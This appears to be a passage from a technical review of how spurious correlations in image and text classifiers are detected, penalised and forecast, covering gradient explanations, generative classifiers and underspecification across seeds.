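Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, test the classifier itself on real photographs, so they need neither a robust copy nor a diffusion model. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, which become its input tokens, and it accepts any number of tokens, so one can delete a patch without painting over it. Instead of using gradients, they delete each of the 196 patches in turn and record how much the probability of the correct class falls.

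They then divide the largest fall outside the object's bounding box by the largest fall inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box. The table gives the average ratio for three networks with the same architecture. One was trained with labels, and the other two were pre-trained without labels, one using DINO and the other MAE.

| Training | Images that all three networks label correctly | Images that at least one mislabels |
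|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.84 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that models focus more on relevant features when they classify an image correctly, but this holds mainly for small objects. When the object covers more than 80 patches, the ratio is lower for the mislabelled images in two of the three networks. The standard deviations also exceed all six averages, so a few extreme images strongly influence them.

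High ratios identify some plausible shortcuts, such as watermarks. Among correctly labelled images, "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the highest ratios in all three networks. These objects are tiny, and the networks often appear to recognise them from the surrounding keyboard, players or table. In earlier studies, all five of Singla and Feizi's features for "space bar" were spurious, and Neuhaus and colleagues noted that the puck is often not visible in cropped test images.

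Deleting one patch at a time can miss a shortcut spread over many patches. In a typical zebra photograph from the example, the zebra's stripes contribute 2 to the log odds and the grass contributes 8. If the zebra covers 10 patches and the grass covers 160, each zebra patch contributes 0.2 and each grass patch 0.05. The ratio of grass to zebra contributions per patch would be about 0.25, so the classifier would appear to rely on the animal even though the grass contributes four times as much in total.

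Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned three vision transformers to classify invasive breast masses in mammograms. The influential patches lay within the breast in some images but outside it in others, for example on fatty tissue of the chest. These few examples don't show how often the problem occurs or whether it changes diagnoses. Kang and colleagues also haven't compared their ratios with known cases of spurious reliance, which are rarely available on a large scale.

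### Gradients that mark the wrong pixels

A common way to read an input gradient is to assume that the pixels with the largest values matter most to the decision. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this assumption as follows:

1. Rank the pixels of every image by the size of the logit gradient.
2. Make one dataset that keeps only the top-ranked pixels and another that keeps the same number of bottom-ranked pixels.
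3. Train a new network on each dataset and subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's.

The difference should be positive if large gradients mark informative pixels. It was negative for ordinary ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever the datasets kept less than 40% of the pixels. Simpler networks had a positive difference on photographs of house numbers and a difference close to zero on small pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks had a positive difference on all four collections, and it grew with the strength of the training. The gradient of the loss gave similar results, so shift freedom doesn't explain the failure.

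The test measures how much information the pixels give a new network, which may differ from the information the original network uses. The positions of the deleted pixels can also reveal the object's outline. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which part of each image determined the label. Each image stacks a handwritten 0 or 1 and a meaningless square pattern, in random order. Ordinary networks labelled 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed their answers. Yet these networks' gradients were large on both the digit and the pattern. The gradients of robust networks were large only on the digit.

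Shah and colleagues call their explanation feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also highlights places where informative features appear in other images. When they always put the digit at the top, the ordinary networks' gradients no longer highlighted the pattern. They also prove that leakage can occur in a very wide network with one hidden layer. In their simplified data, the signal appears in one of several possible blocks. A network that separates the classes by the widest possible margin can have equally large gradients in all those blocks and zero gradients where the signal never appears.

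Leakage comes from how ordinary networks behave around their training images, not from the ideal label gradient. For a classifier of noisy images, the ideal gradient is the detail that a label adds to the denoised image. If the digit is clearly at the bottom, the best denoiser restores the same square pattern at the top for either label, so the gradient there is zero. The gradient would show faint traces of a digit in both halves only if the noise hid which half contained the digit. Because ordinary networks leak, a large gradient on the grass in one zebra photograph does not show that the grass affected that decision.

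### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in training data and checked whether explanations revealed them. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to every training image of one class. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images made the network assign more than 85% of them to that class. In their normal networks, this figure was below 10%.

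Gradient maps were compared using an index of visual similarity, on which 0.5 to 0.7 is a moderate match. The table gives the results for plain input gradients and the hospital tag.

| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged images: map of the network with the shortcut and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Tagged images: map of the normal network and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
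| Untagged images: maps of the two networks | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The gradients of a network with the shortcut highlight the tag, but a normal network's gradients highlight it nearly as much, and slightly more for dogs. A highlighted tag in a gradient map is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it. The methods also did poorly at revealing the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

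A user who doesn't suspect the tag may inspect only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps for such images don't reveal the problem. The two networks' maps differ, with similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42, but a user has no normal network for comparison and wouldn't know what the difference meant.

A gradient can also miss an absent tag because the network's tag detector is inactive. Suppose a network detects the tag with max(0, t − 1), where t is the tag's contrast. At t = 0, the gradient with respect to t is zero, however strongly a full tag would affect the output. A picture generated over many steps may reach the region where the detector responds, which is one advantage of samples over gradient maps. Adebayo and colleagues did not test generated pictures, so it is unclear how often this works.

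They also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Among people who weren't warned about possible shortcuts, those who saw averaged gradient maps gave the classifier with the shortcut a median rating of 3, while those who saw only its predictions gave it a 4. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier, and adding a warning did not lower the rating further. The only group that rejected it, with a median rating of 2, had received both a warning and a test of how much the classifier depended on named concepts, including the shortcut.

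*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a measure for comparing types of explanation. But measuring how much information an explanation contains would not show that people can use that information.

### Penalising gradients

Penalising the gradient during training can also help remove a shortcut. In the zebra example, penalising all components of the gradient equally does not help. Each class varies equally in all directions around its mean, so the best linear classifier still weights the ground twice as heavily as the stripes, whatever the strength of the penalty.

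*Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) tested such penalties on two datasets with known shortcuts. In CelebA-Hair, most people with blond hair are women, and in Waterbirds, the background usually matches the type of bird. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately, such as blond men.

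| Training | CelebA-Hair | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.9% | 62.9% |
| Score matching | 59.8% | 58.2% |
| Penalty on one logit's gradient | 82.7% | 58.2% |
| Penalty on the gradient of the implied log density | 85.6% | 63.8% |

The penalty on a single logit's gradient helps greatly with hair colour but hurts on Waterbirds, possibly because it favours features spread over many pixels, which a network can detect with a small gradient at each one. Hair covers a fair part of a portrait, but in Waterbirds the background covers more of the image than the bird does. Score matching doesn't help consistently either, and there is no reason to expect it to, because an accurate density of the training photographs includes their spurious correlations.

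The last row shows the method that Yang and colleagues propose, which penalizes the gradient of the log-sum-exp of the logits. On CelebA-Hair, its advantage over the single-logit penalty is smaller than the variation between training runs. The same is true of its gain over ordinary training on Waterbirds. Shift freedom also makes the penalty hard to interpret, because a network could reduce it to zero without changing any decision. Any benefit must therefore come from how real networks share features between logits.

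If someone already knows the shortcut, training can penalise the gradient only there. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, study this approach, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2017. A person marks the irrelevant pixels of each training image with a mask m, and training minimises

Σ_n L(x_n, y_n) + λ Σ_n ‖m_n ∇f(x_n)‖²

where the mask multiplies the gradient pixel by pixel. In the zebra example, a strong enough penalty on the ground leaves the log odds 2x_1. The classifier no longer uses the grass, and its accuracy on photographs like the training set falls from 98.7% to 84.1%.

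In a flexible network, the penalty can fail because it applies only at the training images. The output can be flat in x_2 at every training image and still rise between them. Heo and colleagues prove for one family of smooth random functions that the penalty limits the effect of larger changes only if the functions are very smooth. Smoothing that strong can harm accuracy, so they also train the network on images whose masked pixels an attack has changed to raise the loss.

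That method works poorly when many pixels are irrelevant. Heo and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler version that uses random noise instead of an attack. Suppose that D irrelevant features each equal the label and one relevant feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. A linear model trained with noise of variance 1 added to each irrelevant feature gives the relevant one a weight of K/(K + D). For K = 10, this weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature but 0.01 with 1,000, because the noise averages out across the irrelevant features.

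The comparison of the methods uses three datasets. The first places a simple decoy beside each handwritten digit, which indicates the correct label in training but a wrong one in the test. The second shows healthy and diseased leaves, and its test images have the background replaced with a constant colour. In the third, half of the benign skin lesions have a coloured patch beside them. The table again gives the accuracy for the worst group.

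| Training | Digits with decoys | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty on the mask | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Attacks within the mask | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Both | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

The gradient penalty alone raised accuracy on benign skin lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered it on cancerous ones from 79.6% to 63.2%. The ordinary network had probably treated a missing patch as a sign of cancer, which helped it label the cancerous lesions. With both methods together, accuracy was 69.6% on the benign lesions and 70.4% on the cancerous ones.

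All these methods require masks, which are laborious to draw by hand. For six ImageNet classes, Heo and colleagues used the masks that Singla and Feizi had derived from a robust classifier's features. They measured how much a network depends on the object rather than its surroundings. Combining the penalty with attacks raised this measure from 47.9 to 65.0, while accuracy fell from 96.4% to 94.6%.

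## Whether the implied distribution predicts errors on new data

Finding a shortcut is most useful if it shows in advance where a classifier will fail. In the zebra example, one can calculate the failure exactly. The ideal classifier answers "zebra" when x_1 + 2x_2 is positive, where x_1 measures the stripes and x_2 the yellowness of the ground. For zebras like those in the training set, this sum has mean 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 and variance 1 + 4 = 5. The share of zebras that the classifier gets right is therefore

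Φ(5/√5) = Φ(2.24) = 98.7%

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. Now suppose that the new photographs show zebras on green pasture and horses on dry grass. The mean of x_2 for zebras becomes −2, the sum has mean 1 − 4 = −3, and the share falls to

Φ(−3/√5) = Φ(−1.34) = 9.0%

The figures for horses are the same by symmetry. The table also includes two simpler classifiers and a case where half of each animal's photographs have yellow ground and half have green.

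| Features used | Backgrounds as in training | Backgrounds unrelated to the animal | Backgrounds reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes and ground | 98.7% | 53.9% | 9.0% |
| Ground only | 97.7% | 50.0% | 2.3% |
| Stripes only | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The gradient of the log odds supplies the weights for this calculation. Information about how the new photographs differ must come from another source, because neither the classifier nor its training data contains it.

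A perfect model of the training photographs does no better, so modelling the density does not by itself remove a shortcut. The log densities of the two classes differ by 2(x_1 + 2x_2), so a classifier built from the exact densities makes the same decisions and also scores 9.0%.

### Generative classifiers on shifted data

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) nevertheless found that generative classifiers depend less on shortcuts than discriminative ones do. For images, they trained a diffusion model with labels and, much as in Metzer and colleagues' test, classified a noisy photograph by choosing the label with which the model denoised it best. For text, they trained a language model that is given the label before the text, and chose the label that made the text most probable.

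The experiments used five datasets. Waterbirds and CelebA have known shortcuts, background and gender respectively. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from three hospitals for training and from a fourth for testing. FMoW contains satellite images, with training and test images from different periods and large differences between regions. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, and mentions of groups such as Muslims or women correlate with the label.

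The comparison includes ordinary discriminative classifiers and three methods meant to counter shortcuts that haven't been identified in advance. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased network and gives more weight to the examples it does poorly on when training a second network. Just Train Twice retrains with extra copies of the examples that had a high loss. The third method balances the classes. Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch and chose settings without using the shifted data.

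In the table, "shifted" accuracy is for the new hospital in Camelyon17 and for the worst group in the other collections.

| Collection | Ordinary, usual test | Generative, usual test | Ordinary, shifted | Best of the three methods, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
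| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier had the highest accuracy on shifted data in every comparison, though by only half a point on CelebA. On Waterbirds and FMoW, it was also more accurate on unshifted data, and the relationship between its two accuracies matched that of the discriminative classifiers, so its gains there may come from being a better classifier overall. On CelebA and CivilComments, it did better on shifted data than its accuracy on unshifted data would suggest, which is stronger evidence that it relies on different features from the discriminative classifiers.

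Li and colleagues argue that once a discriminative classifier confidently labels the examples that a shortcut gets right, its loss on them is almost zero, so it learns nothing more from them about the other features. It then memorises the exceptions, while a generative classifier has to keep modelling the whole input. On CivilComments, the parameter gradient for the majority of comments soon vanished in the discriminative classifier and rose slightly in the generative one. That fits the explanation but does not confirm it, because a generative model can always raise the likelihood of a single example, whichever features it is learning.

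They also tested whether model size or the image encoder explained the diffusion model's advantage. The diffusion model has 395 million parameters and the smallest discriminative network has 26 million, but larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds. The diffusion model also works on codes from a pre-trained image encoder. Replacing this encoder with a simple linear compression of image patches lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 79.4% to 61.7%, so the encoder accounts for part of the gain there, but 61.7% is still almost twice the discriminative figure. The same replacement raised accuracy at the new Camelyon17 hospital to 93.8%.

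### When a density model prefers the right feature

The zebra calculation is compatible with these results because the ground in that example predicts the label more reliably than the stripes do. Li and colleagues also studied artificial data in which the core feature, which defines the label, is more reliable than the spurious one. The core feature has mean +1 or −1 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The spurious feature takes one of two values and agrees with the label 90% of the time. Another 1,024 features are noise.

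A typical core value contributes 2/0.15², or about 89, to the ideal log odds, while the spurious feature contributes at most log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, so the ideal classifier gives the spurious feature almost no weight. Linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that fits a Gaussian to each class with a shared covariance, also gave it almost no weight after 16 examples. Logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart, gave it substantial weight until trained on thousands of examples. With few examples and many noise features, logistic regression can use the spurious feature to classify most examples and the noise features to fit the exceptions.

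This fits both Thiry and Guth's analysis of how many examples each kind of training needs and the classical trade-off that *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025) describes.

The advantage disappeared when Li and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the core feature to 0.6. Discriminant analysis then did worse than logistic regression on both the usual and the shifted data, partly because it treats the two-valued spurious feature as a Gaussian. The core feature now contributes about 5.6 to the log-odds on average. The spurious feature should still contribute 2.2, but the Gaussian model gives it 4.4. With unlimited data, discriminant analysis would label 63% of the exceptions correctly, compared with 84% for the ideal classifier, which logistic regression can represent exactly.

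A density model therefore relies most on the feature that agrees most consistently with the label in the training data, as far as its assumptions allow it to capture that agreement. In most photographs the animal determines the label, so they are more like the artificial data with a clear core feature than the zebra example. An image with a faint tumour beside a hospital tag may be more like the zebra example, and in that case even a perfect density model would use the tag.

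### Following a correlation in generated faces

A generative classifier can also produce images that show what it has learned. Li and colleagues repeatedly generated faces from the same starting noise while training a classifier on CelebA. They report that blond men, who are rare in the dataset, became more probable during training, and conclude that the model was learning a weaker correlation between hair colour and gender.

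A few faces generated from fixed noise are weak evidence about a probability. At each stage of training, one could instead generate thousands of faces labelled "blond", count the men, and compare the count with worst-group accuracy. Li and colleagues tracked accuracy averaged over the two classes, which can rise even if accuracy on blond men does not.

Generating a feature is not enough to show that the classifier uses it, though they claim it is. The fence in the zebra example appears in samples of both classes and cancels in the log odds. The feature has to be more common in samples of one class than in samples of another.

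Good samples are not necessary for good decisions either. The model already had a class-balanced accuracy of 90% when its faces still had obvious defects. Li and colleagues explain this by mixing each class density with the same unrelated density q:

p̃(x|y) = λ p(x|y) + (1 − λ) q(x)

When two equally common classes are compared, q cancels and the decision stays the same. But if λ is tiny, nearly every sample comes from q. Adding q resembles shift freedom, except that it adds the same function to the densities instead of the log densities.

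### Contrary results on text

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, came to the opposite conclusion for text. They began with artificial data much like Li and colleagues', but used the same procedure to train a discriminative neural network with 17,410 parameters and a generative one, a density model called MADE, with 18,440. They avoided discriminant analysis because its exact formula might give it an advantage over a method that learns by gradient descent.

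The discriminative network did better at every amount of training data, both overall and in the worst group. With many noise features, MADE fell almost to chance. A pair of small transformers gave the same ranking.

The two networks have the same number of parameters but are not equally suited to the data. Within each class, the spurious feature forms two clusters, one for the 90% of examples that follow the correlation and one for the exceptions. MADE can only fit a single Gaussian to both. If the clusters are narrow, this fit doubles the feature's contribution to the log odds, as in discriminant analysis, and more data cannot correct the error. So the experiment shows that a poor density model can increase reliance on a shortcut, but it provides less evidence about the effect of a good one.

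Kasa and colleagues then had a language model rewrite positive film reviews in teenage slang and negative ones in Shakespearean English, with up to 90% of the training reviews following this rule. At 90%, the generative GPT-2 model classified almost none of the worst group correctly, compared with about 27% for the discriminative BERT model. The researchers report an overall accuracy of about 90% for both models. That figure must come from reviews that still follow the rule, because a classifier that fails on one of four equally sized groups cannot exceed 75%.

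On CivilComments, they tested models of several sizes. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Model | 3.3 million parameters | 30 million | 120 million | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2, label before the text | 0% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-2, label after the text | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |

Only the second row describes a generative classifier in the strict sense. The model in the third row learns to predict the text and then the label, so it classifies with p(y|x), as a discriminative model does.

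The smallest generative model had an overall accuracy of 88.6%, and its other scores are exactly those of a classifier that labels every comment harmless. It had probably learned to do that, so the zero is not evidence about shortcuts.

Kasa and colleagues' results for the larger models do conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who also compared the two label positions using the same architecture for both. Li and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 61.4% with the label first and 35.4% with the label last, whereas Kasa and colleagues got better results with the label last.

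Model selection may explain much of this. Li and colleagues selected models by their average accuracy over the two classes, which favors models that find toxic comments. Kasa and colleagues used a measure weighted by class size, which depends mostly on the harmless majority. Li and colleagues' generative classifier had an overall accuracy of 79.8%, below the 88.6% for labeling everything harmless, so it must have flagged many harmless comments. A classifier that labels comments toxic more often does better on groups of toxic comments, whether or not it uses a shortcut. Comparing both types of classifier at the same false-alarm rate would separate this effect from that of the shortcut. Kasa and colleagues also trained each text model with only one random seed.

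### Shape, texture and human errors

Some evidence for generative classifiers comes from the images they misclassify. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned text-to-image models into classifiers and tested them on 17 sets of unusual images, such as sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs. One set, also used by Chang Ortega and colleagues, contains images whose shapes and textures conflict. The shape score is the percentage of decisions that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. People score 96%.

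To compare errors, they used error consistency, which measures whether a model and a person fail on the same images:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If both are right on 90% of images and their errors are unrelated, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of images. If the observed figure is 88%, κ is 0.06/0.18, or 0.33.

| Model | Shape score | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
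|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen, generative | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion, generative | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, with 80 text prompts | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B, discriminative | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50, discriminative | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training and testing | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

Jaini and colleagues included the last row to test whether noise alone could produce a shape preference. It could, but accuracy and error consistency fell, so a high shape score does not guarantee human-like errors.

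Imagen also processes images at only 64 by 64 pixels. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) therefore removed fine detail from the images they gave to a large CLIP model. Shrinking the images to Imagen's resolution raised CLIP's error consistency from 0.28 to 0.35, and a moderate blur raised it to 0.37. CLIP's shape score also rose. Imagen's lead therefore does not require generative training. Training may still have a separate effect, as Chang Ortega and colleagues' comparison with a fixed architecture suggests.

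The measures are uncertain. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) resampled the data for 52 earlier models and found that many differences between models were not statistically significant, although the gap between models and people is probably real. Even with 400 images, a 95% confidence interval for error consistency can be 0.2 wide. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that the textures in the shape test retain colours and pieces of outline, and that people answered by clicking on icons, which may have favoured shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also found shape information in the textures.

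### Models that differ only after a shift

The zebra classifier fails because the rule that works best on the training data is wrong for the new data. A classifier can also fail when many rules fit the training data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* and distinguish it from the structural conflict in the zebra example.

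We can change the example slightly so that every training zebra has x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 2, and every horse has x_1 = -1 and x_2 = -2. A linear classifier with weights a and b then classifies all of them correctly whenever a + 2b is positive. If the backgrounds reverse, so that x_2 changes sign, these classifiers get every photograph right when a is greater than 2b and every photograph wrong when a is smaller. They all have the same test accuracy before the reversal, so test accuracy does not predict which ones will fail.

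Adding noise to the training inputs removes the ambiguity, but the classifier still relies on the shortcut. The ideal log odds become 2(x_1 + 2x_2)/σ², so the ground has twice the weight of the stripes, and the classifier gets every clean photograph wrong after the reversal. Training with noise makes the classifier give more weight to the feature that differs more between the classes, regardless of which feature defines the labels.

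D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in real networks by changing only the random seed. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. The ObjectNet test set shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
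|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Strongly pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Strongly altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied far more on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of which network would be most accurate on altered images. On ObjectNet their accuracies were similar, yet two ResNets gave different answers for 51% of the images, compared with 16% on ImageNet.

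Seeds also affected how much language models relied on shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge whether two sentences have similar meanings. The models' agreement with human judgements ranged from 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

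Ten networks trained to detect eye disease differed more in accuracy on images from a camera that was absent from the training data than on the standard test set.

### Can samples forecast the failures?

Networks that differ only in their seed learned from the same data, so a density model of that data cannot distinguish them, but pictures generated with each network's own label gradients might. In the example with weights a and b, the label gradient directly gives the ratio of the weights and so identifies the classifiers that will fail. In a real network, the relevant difference may be a sensitivity to pixelation, which may not be recognisable in a picture.

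No published study appears to have used samples to predict which of several equally accurate models will fail, and then scored the predictions. The closest work found errors by looking at generated images and confirmed them on real photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues did this with bird feeders, and Augustin and colleagues with spoons and bridges. These studies correctly predicted that certain errors exist, but scoring the method would also require counting the predictions that failed and the errors that the images did not reveal.

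*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) tests forecasts based on other measurements, comparing predicted with actual losses of accuracy for twelve network architectures. Measures based on how easily the old images can be told apart from the new ones had the second-highest correlation with the actual losses, but they gave the worst forecasts for natural shifts. The correlation reflects the best line through results that are already known, while the forecasts had to use a line fitted to artificial shifts, which did not fit the natural ones. A similar correlation for generated samples would therefore not be enough to show that they predict errors on new data.

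Another approach is to generate test images with a chosen change and count the classifier's errors. Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, built a tool that does this for background, lighting and other attributes. They found that simple ways of generating the images often introduced other changes too, which made the errors hard to interpret. To reduce these unwanted changes, they first adapted the image generator to the dataset.

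Pictures made by gradient ascent on a network's output are a worse substitute for new photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks process these pictures differently only because they are unfamiliar, by comparing them with photographs of objects not in ImageNet. That degree of unfamiliarity did not explain the difference. Errors on the generated pictures may therefore do little to predict errors on unusual photographs.

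A proper test could use D'Amour and colleagues' design. Researchers would train 50 networks with different seeds, generate images with each, and use the images to rank the networks by their dependence on backgrounds. They would measure accuracy on photographs with exchanged backgrounds only after fixing the ranking. The ranking would have to predict that accuracy better than a ranking based on ordinary test accuracy, and better than one based on editing the backgrounds of a few training photographs, which takes less work than generating images.

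### Policies and reward models

The same questions arise for a policy, a network that chooses an agent's actions from what it observes. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies five agents in CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels that researchers use to study generalisation. Each agent played ten levels. The study uses Grad-CAM and a method that traces an output back through the layers to map the parts of the screen that influence the agents. These maps help to explain behaviour on the levels studied, but a forecast would have to predict the agents' scores on other levels.

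For a policy that samples its actions from a softmax, the label gradient has an exact meaning however well the network was trained, because the network's probabilities are by definition the true probabilities of the agent's actions. If the observations have a smooth density, the gradient of an action's log probability is the score of the observations in which the agent takes that action minus the score of all its observations. The gradient describes what the agent does, which may differ from what its designers wanted.

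Reward models, which rate a language model's answers, commonly learn from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. The loss depends only on the difference between the two ratings, so adding any function of the prompt to both ratings does not change the loss, which is another form of shift freedom. Even with perfect training, the gradient of the rating would show what makes people prefer an answer, not how common such answers are.
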